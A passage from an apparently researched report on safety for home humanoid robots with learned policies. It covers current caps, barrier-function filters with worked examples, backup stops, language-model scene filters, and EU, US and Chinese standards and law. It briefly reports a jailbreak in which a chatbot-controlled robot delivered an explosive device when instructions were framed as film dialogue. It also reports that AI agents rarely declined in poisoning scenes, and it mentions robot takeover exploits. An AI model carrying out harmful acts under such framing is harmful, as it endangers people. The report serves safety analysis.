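If a motor can push with at most 50 N, no policy can make it push harder. Sinha and colleagues argue that hardware limits how much protection any software can provide, and that soft materials reduce the harm from control failures, which they regard as inevitable.

Even when a robot needs motors strong enough to lift laundry, engineers can cap the electric current that each motor receives. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, so capping the current at 30% of its maximum limits the force to about 30% of its maximum. This protects people from a faulty policy only if the computer that runs the policy cannot change the cap. The same cap also applies whatever the arm is touching, so an arm allowed to push hard enough to lift a pot could push equally hard on a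 toddler's face.

Collision detection stops or reverses the arm when it touches something, regardless of why the policy moved it there. The controller detects contact as an unexplained difference between the force each motor should need and the force it actually supplies.

Housework makes this harder. If the robot scrubs a pan with 30 N, its detector has to tolerate that much force, and it may then tolerate the same force against someone's hand. Touch sensors over the robot's whole body, which Sinha and colleagues recommend, could help by showing where the contact is.

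### The mathematics of a safety filter

A safety filter acts before contact, checking each command from the policy and changing any that would break a limit. Many recent filters use a method called a control barrier function. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the method as fast and minimally invasive, and reports that researchers have begun to add it to VLAs.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, set out the steps. Engineers choose a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. Safety then means

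*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

The filter also limits how quickly *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The value of *h* can fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but it cannot fall at the boundary, where it is zero. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

Many commands may satisfy this condition. The filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for, which means that it minimises

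‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖²

where *u*ₚ is the policy's command and *u* is the command that the robot carries out. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a person. If *d* is the distance between them, *h* = *d* − 0.3. When the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*. With *α* = 2 per second, the condition becomes

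*v* ≤ 2(*d* − 0.3)

The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.8 m away, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. If the policy asks for 0.6 m/s at both distances, the filter allows the command at 0.8 m and reduces it to 0.2 m/s at 0.4 m. It does not change sideways motion, since that doesn't bring the robot closer.

A robot that always moves as fast as the limit allows approaches the boundary more and more slowly. If it starts 0.8 m away, it is 7 cm from the boundary after one second and 1 cm after two, and in theory it never crosses.

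The constant *α* determines how late the robot brakes. To stay within the limit, the robot has to decelerate at *α* × *v*. At a speed of 1 m/s, that is 2 m/s² with *α* = 2 and 10 m/s² with *α* = 10. The second figure is about the rate at which a dropped object speeds up, so engineers have to choose an *α* that requires no more braking than the motors can deliver. Ravichandran and colleagues used 0.25 on a four-legged robot. In the example above, that value would limit the approach speed to 0.125 m/s at a distance of 0.8 m.

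### A person who walks towards the robot

Now let the person walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, which is a brisk walk. The distance shrinks by *v* + 1.6 metres every second, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ 2(*d* − 0.3) − 1.6

A negative speed means that the robot has to back away.

| Distance | Highest approach speed, person standing | Highest approach speed, person walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
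| 1.1 m | 1.6 m/s | 0 |
| 0.8 m | 1.0 m/s | −0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | −1.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | −1.6 m/s |

The robot has to start retreating when the person is 1.1 m away. If the person walks another two metres, the robot needs about 1.3 m of clear floor behind it. A robot at a kitchen counter rarely has that much room. A robot that can't reverse faster than 1 m/s also breaks the condition once the person comes within 0.6 m.

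Ravichandran and colleagues' filter can always find an acceptable command when hazards stay put, because standing still never brings the robot closer to them. Standing still doesn't stop a walking person from getting closer, so the guarantee then depends on the robot having room to retreat. Being walked into is a minor problem if the robot has soft covers and empty hands, but a serious one if it is holding a knife.

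A filter also needs to account for how fast the person is moving, and not all filters do. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) put a filter around the π0.5 model to keep a robot arm away from a moving object. The filter tracks the object's position but has no term for its velocity. It covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five egg-shaped zones and keeps each one clear of the object.

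In simulation, the filter cut the share of attempts in which the arm disturbed the object from 65.6% to 27.3%. A small real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished its task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without.

That is a clear improvement, but far from a guarantee. The simulated objects moved at 5 cm/s at most, about 32 times slower than the person in the example. Better perception would not have prevented every collision. In one condition, the filter's collision rate was 22.4% with its own estimates and 18.4% when Agarwal and Raghunathan gave it the object's exact shape and motion. The remaining collisions presumably come from simplifications in the filter, such as its approximate model of how the forearm moves.

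Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter also has a fallback that is unsuitable for a home. When the filter can't find a command that satisfies all its limits, it carries out the policy's own command, even though that command may break those limits.

### Switching to a backup controller

If the policy produces nonsense or a camera fails, correcting individual commands is not enough, and the robot needs another controller that can bring it to a safe state. Tsai and colleagues describe some systems that keep a backup path ready while the policy acts, and others that switch to a verified alternative.

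The robot has to switch to the backup while the backup can still work. Before each command, a monitor predicts where the robot would end up and whether the backup could still make the robot safe from there. The command goes ahead only if it could; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, from a position where the monitor has already confirmed it works.

For example, suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the backup brakes at 2 m/s². Braking takes 25 cm, and the robot covers another 10 cm if the monitor lets one more command through. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup before the free space ahead falls below 35 cm. Engineers don't need to understand the policy to test this braking rule as thoroughly as a vacuum's stair rule.

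But the backup has to suit what the robot is carrying. If a full cup limits braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.1 m to stop instead of 0.35 m. A two-legged robot also has to keep its balance while it slows down.

In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) measured this effect on a real arm moving an open container of water at about 0.5 m/s. They compared a fast, smooth stop planned without accounting for the liquid with one that was planned to keep the liquid's surface within 5 degrees of level, using a model of the liquid as a swinging pendulum.

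With water 6 cm deep, the ordinary stop took 0.72 seconds and tilted the surface by 26.4 degrees, while the careful stop took 0.99 seconds and tilted it by 5.0 degrees. The container was 8 cm across, so the water rose about 20 mm up its side in the ordinary stop and about 3.5 mm in the careful one. At another point in the arm's path, the careful stop was as quick as the ordinary one and still reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees.

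Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 43 cm in the extra 0.27 seconds. The controller also needs a good model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the model's pendulum 50% too long, the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees. They fitted the model to a simple cylinder and acknowledge that ordinary mugs are harder. A home robot would have to estimate the shape of each cup and how full it is before it could stop safely while carrying it.

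### Filters that read the scene

A filter that keeps an arm away from people and furniture would still let it carry a full cup over a laptop. To prevent this, the filter needs a limit that depends on what the robot is holding and what is below it. An AI model can supply such limits while the robot works, and a conventional filter can then enforce them.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind for a robot arm (*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, 2024). It uses cameras to produce a three-dimensional map with a label on each object. It then prompts a language model, GPT-4o, with what the arm is holding and each object nearby, and the model returns limits on how the arm may move. For a cup of water near a laptop, the arm must not pass above the laptop, should move cautiously near it and should keep the cup upright. For a dry sponge, the model sets no such limits.

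The software turns these answers into geometry and control settings. It extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the whole column as forbidden. Where an answer calls for caution, the software lowers the limit on how fast *h* can fall, in one test to a quarter of the usual rate.

The researchers steered the arm by hand through 40 runs with each type of filter. The table covers five of the eight set-ups and shows the percentage of time that the arm broke at least one limit.

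| Objects on the table | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Scene-reading filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4 | 65.0 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4 | 41.9 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3 | 49.9 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.1 | 30.9 | 0 |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but did little for the candle. Brunke and colleagues also used their filter with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

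The zeros show that the filter enforced the limits it had, but not that those limits were complete, because the language model had written the rules that the researchers counted violations against. In a separate test with just over 50 known constraints, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. The rest would make the robot more cautious than necessary. The researchers had adjusted their questions until the model did well on this test, so it would probably do worse with new objects. The scenes also stayed still, except for whatever the robot moved.

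Ravichandran and colleagues tested a similar idea on a robot that walks through places it has not seen. Their system, CORE, gives camera images to a vision-language model, which writes rules such as "stay out of the area around the wet-floor sign". Another model finds the sign in the image, the software marks the area on a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of that area.

CORE behaved correctly in 95% of 60 simulated trials and prevented 93.3% of the dangerous actions. A version whose rules came from a language model before the trial, without any images, behaved correctly in 55% and prevented only 16.6% of the dangerous actions. Most of CORE's advantage therefore came from using images of the scene.

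The researchers then ran 30 trials with Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In half of them, the task led the robot towards a place it should not enter. CORE succeeded in 86.6% of the trials, while an ordinary obstacle filter prevented none of the dangerous actions. In one of CORE's failures, the vision-language model wrote a rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route. In the others, the system put a limit in the wrong place or failed to detect something relevant, but it enforced every correct limit.

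The mathematics worked, and the errors came from misreading the scene. A proof about the filter cannot remove these errors, because it assumes that *h* describes the real danger. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that includes perception errors, and it covers 90% of journeys. A robot that makes 20 journeys a day could enter a forbidden area on two of them without violating the guarantee.

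CORE is also slow. Its model takes 4.1 seconds to interpret an image, and the guarantee holds only if the system detects a hazard before the robot reaches it. That is fast enough for a wet-floor sign, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.6 m in that time, which is more than the length of most kitchens.

### Interrupted with a hot drink

Tsai and colleagues name two conditions a protection must meet throughout a task. Protection validity means the limits the robot enforces still fit the situation. Protection viability means the robot still has a safe way to respond. For a safety filter, validity requires the right *h*, and viability requires at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

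A robot may be carrying a hot drink to the sofa when someone calls it to pick up a toy. If its software deletes the first task's limits when it switches tasks, the robot may turn sharply or open its hand while still holding the cup. The limits should still apply because the drink is still hot. Tsai and colleagues want limits to apply to the object rather than the task, and to end only when the robot has evidence that the danger is over. Here the robot should put the cup down in a safe place and check that its hand is empty before it goes to the toy.

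Now suppose a child runs into the robot's path from one metre away at 1.6 m/s, which gives the robot about 0.6 seconds to respond. If it takes as long to stop as Hynninen and Kyrki's arm, neither the ordinary stop nor the careful one will finish in time, and the ordinary one may throw the drink towards the child. The robot detects the danger and enforces the right limit, but it no longer has a safe response. To keep a safe response available, it should have slowed down when the child entered the room.

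If the robot abandons the delivery and leaves the drink on a table out of the child's reach, it fails at the task but keeps everyone safe. Tsai and colleagues call this safe non-completion and want tests to record it separately from accidents and needless refusals.

A rule can also make matters worse by stopping the robot at the wrong moment. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. The paper instead suggests widening the filter's margin from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, slowing down and putting the pan down further from the child.

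Under the earlier formula, the wider margin would cut the permitted approach speed at 1.2 m from 1.8 m/s to 0.4 m/s if the child stood still. At 0.8 m, the robot would have to back away at 0.4 m/s. Kim and colleagues have not tested this, and it works only if the robot knows that the pan is hot and has somewhere else to put it.

### Should safety be part of the policy?

Safety training can change what the robot tries to do, not just how it moves, which is all a filter can change. When a filter pushes an arm away from a vase, the policy doesn't account for the change until it plans its next batch of movements. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations with stationary objects, the arm avoided the object but failed its task in 1.5% of attempts without the filter and 21.9% with it. A policy trained on collision-free demonstrations might have gone around the object from the start, and would need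 no extra computation while the robot moves.

But training can only teach what its examples cover. Sinha and colleagues note that robot datasets mostly record successes, and that collecting dangerous examples may put people and robots at risk. The refusal training that nearly eliminated dangerous actions in *HazardArena* used the same kinds of scenes as the test.

Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour but argue that it does not create a boundary the model cannot cross. Their guardrail has one gate that reviews the robot's plans and another that checks its movement commands. Both are separate from the policy, and neither the policy nor its user can bypass them. Engineers can test each gate on its own and correct it without retraining the policy.

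Penn Engineering describes a case in which researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards, by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. A cap on current or a distance filter works the same way no matter how the user phrases a request.

The argument is weaker for the gate that reviews plans. Sinha and colleagues point out that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot may need an equally general understanding of safety. In practice, this means using another large AI model. Kim and colleagues concede that such a model may share training data with the policy and so make the same mistakes.

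Suppose the policy and the gate each miss 10% of dangers. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangers get past both. If the gate misses half of the dangers that the policy misses, 5% get past both, which is five times as many. Nobody has measured how often the two miss the same dangers in a home robot.

Separate parts can also interfere with one another. Sinha and colleagues warn that two layers that differ in timing or in how they represent the world can together produce unsafe behaviour that neither would cause alone. For example, if a filter slows an arm carrying a cup, a policy that has already planned the next second of motion may open the hand before the cup reaches the table.

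Kim and colleagues say that separate guardrails are necessary. That seems right for dangers that engineers can express as a limit on force, speed or distance, because a simple layer can enforce such limits whatever the policy does. For dangers that depend on meaning, their paper offers arguments and imagined examples but no experiment comparing a separate guardrail with a better-trained policy. It makes sense to use both guardrails and better training, as the researchers in Penn Engineering's article recommend.

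The slow layer, an AI model that needs several seconds, can then set how wide a margin each object requires, while the fast layer, a filter, enforces it. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter takes about 2 milliseconds per step. Kim and colleagues propose that the fast layer act cautiously until the slow one finishes. A robot that has just picked up an unfamiliar pan would treat it as hot until the slow layer determined otherwise.

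## What do standards and laws require of a home robot with a learned policy?

A maker that puts a safety filter around a learned policy still has to show that the robot is safe enough to sell. For most products, the maker judges this itself by assessing the risks and following a standard, which is a document in which engineers, makers and officials agree on how to make one kind of product safe. Standards are usually voluntary. But laws tend to set only general goals, and following a recognised standard is the easiest way to show that a product meets them.

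Most current rules depend on at least one of the three factors. None of the rules in the table specifically covers a strong home robot that runs on a learned policy and takes any instruction.

| Rule | Does it cover a home humanoid? | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014, personal care robots | Yes, if the maker chooses to follow it | A declared use, simple decisions, mostly low-risk robots |
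| ISO 10218-1:2025, industrial robots | No | Working adults, no public access |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft), balancing robots | No | An industrial workplace |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Probably, from 20 January 2027 | A defined task and movement space |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if product law requires an outside assessor | Another law that identifies the risky products |
| US consumer product law | Yes | A product that stays as it was when sold |
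| US import ban of July 2026 | Only new foreign-made models | None of the three factors, since it concerns security |

### The standard for personal care robots

The standard that fits home robots most closely is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It concentrates on three types of robot. Mobile servant robots fetch things and hand them over, physical assistant robots support a person's movements, and person carriers transport people. A humanoid that brings a drink is a mobile servant robot, and it arguably becomes a physical assistant robot when it helps someone out of a chair.

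The standard covers harm from a robot in its intended use or under conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. ISO (2019) explains in a guide that the maker should apply this by declaring what the robot is for, identifying likely misuses, and changing the design to make them less likely. The maker should also consider any misuse it cannot prevent when setting limits on the robot's use.

This works well for a routine task. One of the guide's examples is a mobile robot that serves food and also dispenses medication to a patient. It belongs to two categories, so its maker should consider the standards for both medical devices and machinery. A home humanoid may enter the medical category on its first day, when its owner asks it to give a grandmother her pills. The maker can exclude medicines from the declared use, but the request is so easy to foresee that the exclusion means little unless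 the robot declines. AI agents rarely declined in the poisoning scenes that Chang and colleagues tested.

The guide also assumes something close to explicit programming. It describes the autonomy of personal care robots as "still considerably low" and often limited to simple decisions. It therefore holds the maker fully responsible for what the robot does by itself, and tells the maker to judge carefully which decisions the robot may take alone. ISO did foresee ambitious chores, such as a servant robot tidying up or preparing drinks by itself, but it expected the maker to be able to review the robot's decisions in advance. Nobody can do that for a VLA that works out its own steps in each kitchen.

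The table of contents of ISO's 2014 standard shows that the committee expected more danger from the robot's motion than from its decisions. The standard has about eight pages on hazards from motion and about one on incorrect autonomous decisions.

The standard was written with low-power robots in mind, though low power matters less in the text itself. According to the guide, the standard covers low-risk robots intensively because makers mostly produced such robots at the time. ISO also acknowledged in 2014 that there was no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts, and suggested that later editions might add figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

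The guide asks makers whose software can change to state the limits of use. Any person or company that alters the software beyond those limits has to carry out a new risk assessment. With a conventional program, it is fairly clear who altered what. But if an owner teaches a humanoid a new chore by talking to it, the robot may do something nobody has assessed, even though no code has changed.

### A revision that is still waiting

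BSI's *Robotics*, a notice from Britain's standards body, gives the reasons for revising ISO 13482. The market was young in 2014, so the committee had little real-world experience and paid too little attention to the hazards of each robot type. Some requirements also did not reflect which parts robot makers could buy. The revision is meant to draw on the experience of companies that have since certified robots under the old version.

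ISO's consultation draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and removes the clauses on carrying people. A new annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. Robot vacuums and mowers remain under separate appliance standards, but the draft applies to a machine with several intended uses if any of them falls within its scope, so a humanoid that vacuums and hands people cups would be covered.

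The draft does less about the problems that a learned policy creates. Its clause on autonomous decisions is still about one page long, as in the 2014 version. The 2014 scope included domestic animals and property where appropriate, while the draft's scope is limited "primarily" to human safety and mentions nothing else. A footnote in both versions warns makers to check whether figures in certain related standards suit elderly people and children, so a maker still has to find or measure some of the numbers that matter most in a home.

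The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 remains the current one. Some commentators describe the standard as "updated in 2025", but ISO lists the revision as a draft that will replace the 2014 edition. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, and in September 2026 Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the new edition was still in the last stage of approval.

### Why the newer industrial standards do not help

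The 2025 industrial standards limit force, speed and mass, but ISO 10218-1 does not cover home robots. Its scope, given in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products, service robots and any use where the public, children or non-working adults have access. It also excludes several things a home humanoid would do, such as moving on a mobile base, lifting people and handling inherently dangerous loads.

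A maker of home robots can still use the standard's limits, such as 50 N for the weakest class, and publish its own measurements, but it could not claim that its robot conforms to it.

ISO 25785-1 addresses the risk that a robot will fall over when its power goes off, which older standards largely ignored. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including two-legged ones. Le Fil Robotique describes a guide for the French trade publication Robot Magazine that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, including drafts on legged locomotion and humanoid data. None of the five had been published by September 2026, and ISO 25785-1 had no announced publication date.

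Even if published, the standard would not cover homes, because it is for industrial sites. Home-robot makers could still use its methods for testing balance and controlled stops. Factories can manage the remaining risk of a fall by keeping people a body length away, but a family in a small kitchen cannot keep that distance.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires makers to assess and reduce the risks of their machines before selling them, and it addresses machine learning directly.

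One such passage is in the list of products that need an outside assessor. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", and machinery with such systems built in. A safety function reduces a risk, so the risk rises if the function fails. A notified body, which is an organisation designated by a member state, must take part in assessing these products, even if the maker follows a recognised standard. When the system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system. Makers can assess most other machines themselves.

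Under this wording, whether a robot needs an outside assessor can depend on its design. A neural network that recognises children and slows the arm performs a safety function, but a learned policy that decides how to load a dishwasher does not perform one merely because a mistake could hurt someone. If the maker instead relies on a distance filter with hand-written limits for safety, the robot may need no outside assessor, even though a neural network chooses all its actions.

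The rule gives makers a reason to keep their safety functions simple, which is mostly good. But it may also discourage them from adding scene-reading filters like those Brunke and colleagues tested, because such a filter is the part most likely to require the assessor's review.

The term "self-evolving" is also open to dispute when a maker trains a policy, freezes its parameters and installs the same copy in every robot. A narrow reading would exclude this policy because it does not change in use, while a broader one would include it because its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer. For a safety engineer, the broader reading makes more sense because a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning.

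A second passage covers the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". They must also allow people to correct the machine at all times, and record data on the decisions of software that performs safety functions.

The first requirement is clear for a robot mower, whose task is cutting grass and whose space is the lawn. The maker of a humanoid that does whatever its owner asks can define the task as housework in general, but that limit rules out very little. The maker can instead list the permitted chores and make the robot decline everything else, which is safer but makes the robot less attractive to buyers.

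The Regulation may not apply to every home humanoid. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a maker might argue that a robot sold for housework is such an appliance. The draft of the new ISO 13482 includes an annex that links its clauses to the Regulation's requirements, which suggests that its drafters expect the Regulation to apply at least to service robots in general.

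The Regulation will also take effect before makers have the standards that were supposed to show them how to comply. Le Fil Robotique points out that no harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance, fully describes the safety of a walking humanoid. It also notes that the applicable standards depend on what a robot is used for, so the same humanoid may face different requirements on a production line and in a service job.

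### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest product-related duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, the AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by listed EU safety laws, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The listed laws include the machinery rules.

For home robots, whether the high-risk duties apply depends largely on the second condition, third-party assessment. The AI Act's definition of a safety component includes a part whose failure endangers people, which could well describe a learned policy that controls a strong arm. But if the Machinery Regulation lets the maker assess the robot without a notified body, the high-risk duties do not apply. The design choice that avoids the notified body may therefore avoid these duties too.

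Where they apply, the duties partly make up for the loss of explicit programming by producing evidence about a network that nobody can read. The maker has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust enough. The duties do not set how accurate or robust a kitchen robot must be, so standards would still have to define that.

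The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2027 as the date its duties would begin for AI in products of this kind. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Le Fil Robotique reports that the changes to the timetable do not postpone the Machinery Regulation. If the AI Act's duties began on the 2028 date, makers could sell robots under the Regulation for more than eighteen months before then.

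### Consumer product law in the United States

Most consumer products in the United States need no safety approval before they go on sale. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it has to report the defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which can seek a recall. The CPSC dealt with overheating pool robots and mowers this way, without any standard written for the purpose.

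That approach suits a product whose faults are the same in every unit and stay the same after sale. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, argues that it is a poor fit for robots with learned policies, because makers keep updating them and some may learn from their owners. He reports that the CPSC recognises that testing such products before sale is not enough, but had not completed a mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI by March 2026.

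A recall also requires someone to recognise a pattern. Five reports of the same model of mower battery overheating point to one cause, but five reports of humanoids dropping, spilling or bumping into things in different homes may result from one flaw in the policy or from five unrelated ones. An update may also have changed the policy between the first report and the last.

### The ban on new foreign-made robots

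The most forceful American action so far restricts robots by where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it is barred from authorising on national security grounds. Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

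According to FCC (2026), national security agencies gave two grounds for the ban: dependence on foreign supply chains, and cybersecurity weaknesses that could threaten critical infrastructure and people's safety. The agencies warned that attackers could spy on Americans through the robots or "remotely commandeer" them. The ban applies only to new models, so owners can keep their robots and shops can still sell models the FCC has already authorised.

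The ban covers much more than humanoids. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the definition includes mobile robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) that have sensors, a network connection and software for functions such as navigation. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and mowers are included if they meet the definition. The ban can therefore apply to a 5 kg vacuum made abroad, but it does not apply to a 61 kg humanoid made in America. It does not depend on a robot's strength, contact force or type of control software.

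Remote takeover is a real physical hazard, though, because an attacker who controls the motors can bypass whatever caution the policy has learned. K&L Gates describes the incidents that the agencies cited:

- In early 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to thousands of consumer robots in homes, including camera feeds and maps. Reports put the number as high as 7,000.
- In September 2025, an exploit that reportedly affected Unitree robots let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby.
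- In April 2025, a report identified a possible built-in backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots that allowed full remote control.

These cases justify strict security requirements for any networked robot. They are weaker evidence for a rule based on where a robot is made, since a robot made in America can have the same kind of flaw. The agencies' other argument, about supply chains, has nothing to do with whether a robot hurts someone.

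New models can be exempted from the ban in two main ways. The Department of War can approve a device or a class of devices (FCC, 2026). A robot is also exempt if more than 65% of its components, by value, are American, a threshold that rises to 70% in 2029. Neither exemption requires a test of physical safety in the home.

The rules for models already on sale could work against safety. A waiver temporarily lets makers change certain software and firmware, but they need a separate waiver to change the hardware of authorised robots. A maker may therefore need further permission to fit a better brake, while the existing waiver lets it release a new policy whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

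### China's standards

China's rules matter because Chinese companies have roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026). In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. The framework covers topics from shared terms and components to whole machines and their uses, and includes a branch on safety and ethics.

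Such a framework is a plan for the standards that committees should write, so it does not itself require any robot to pass a test. China marks mandatory national standards GB and recommended ones GB/T. The safety branch will bind makers of home robots only if its requirements become mandatory or another law refers to them.

The Chinese government also wants the industry to grow quickly. In 2023, it set a goal of mass-producing humanoids by 2025. Common standards for joints, batteries and data help makers reach that goal even if the standards don't make the robots safer, so the size of the framework is weak evidence of how strictly China will control physical risk.

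### Do the existing rules suffice?

Agility Robotics prefers voluntary standards to binding regulation. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to favour industry-led safety frameworks and to draw on work already under way at ISO and two American bodies, NIST and ASTM. Le Fil Robotique observes that the company has a commercial interest in shaping the rules before governments set them.

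There are still reasonable arguments for this position. The law already holds companies responsible for dangerous products, and ISO's guide states that neither the robot nor an owner who uses it as intended is responsible for its autonomous decisions. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict safety in a home, so a detailed law written now might require the wrong ones. Engineers can also revise a standard without waiting for legislation, though the revision of ISO 13482 has been slow.

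Ingold thinks the gaps are too large to leave to voluntary action. No American agency has authority over all the risks of a home robot, and he argues that courts may struggle to divide the blame for an injury among the hardware maker, the developer of the AI model, the company that combined them and the owner who gave a vague instruction. Sárosi found that safety standards have adapted more slowly than humanoids have advanced, and that fewer studies address standards than physical safety.

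Europe has addressed liability more fully than the other parts of this argument. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. It makes compensation easier to obtain, but it applies only after someone has been hurt.

Ingold mainly proposes sorting robots into four tiers. Smart speakers and fixed cameras form the lowest, followed by mobile robots without arms, mobile robots with arms, and humanoids in care settings. The tiers reflect how far robots have moved beyond routine tasks quite well, because arms greatly increase what a robot can do. They reflect differences in power less well, because a robot vacuum and a 136 kg security robot would both fall into the second tier, although only the security robot can knock down a toddler. Limits on mass and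 contact force would fix this. The top tier also depends on where the robot works, and any home with a baby or a frail grandparent is in effect a care setting.

He also wants regulators to assess robots before sale and approve plans for later updates, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. A maker would state in advance what kinds of changes it plans to make and how it will test them. This approach suits learned policies because a change that improves one skill can damage another, as happened in the tests on π0.5.

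Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* summarises a 2025 report in which Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers makes similar demands for care robots. The Institution wants safety standards tailored to homes, backed by legislation and certification. These would build on ISO 13482 and cover dangers such as tripping, entanglement and accidental contact with vulnerable people. It also calls for repeated testing in varied homes, national monitoring of safety problems and a dedicated regulator. The report's examples include talking companions and smart speakers, which have no arms, so a humanoid that can lift a kettle would need stricter requirements.

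Ingold concedes that assessment before sale would cost money and could put American companies at a disadvantage, and that the current administration is unlikely to create new federal rules soon. The argument for voluntary standards is good for detailed technical tests, which are still changing, but much weaker for incident reports. A duty to report injuries and near misses, along with the robots' operating hours and software version, would not dictate any design, and it would give standards committees the real-world experience they lacked in 2014.

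## What would a new safety argument have to show?

No current standard fits a strong home robot with a learned policy, so its maker has to build much of the safety argument itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that such an argument, which engineers call a safety case, gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results alone don't make a safety case, because the maker also has to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

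Safety cases are common in other industries. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste recommend safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit one.

*Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) lists the main elements of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. For a robot vacuum's stair sensor, the claim might be that the vacuum never drives off a staircase. The evidence is a calculation that it stops within 32 mm, along with tests on real stairs. The argument is that the sensor sits 40 mm ahead of the wheels, so the vacuum stops with 8 mm to spare unless sunlight makes the drop look like solid floor. A safety case also needs a scope, which states the conditions under which the claim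 holds and in this example would have to address sunlight.

### Three published methods

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of assuring the safety of a whole autonomous system into eight stages. The maker first describes where the system will work and what it will do there, then looks for scenarios in which one of the system's decisions could lead to harm. In the next stages, the maker uses these scenarios to develop a concept of safe operation, safety requirements and a design, and deals with failures that the design itself could introduce. Another stage requires the system to detect when it is leaving the conditions its engineers planned for and then follow a strategy that minimises the risk. The last stage is verification.

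SACE leaves individual learned components to an older method, also from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In one of its examples, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Developers turn this into a testable requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit.

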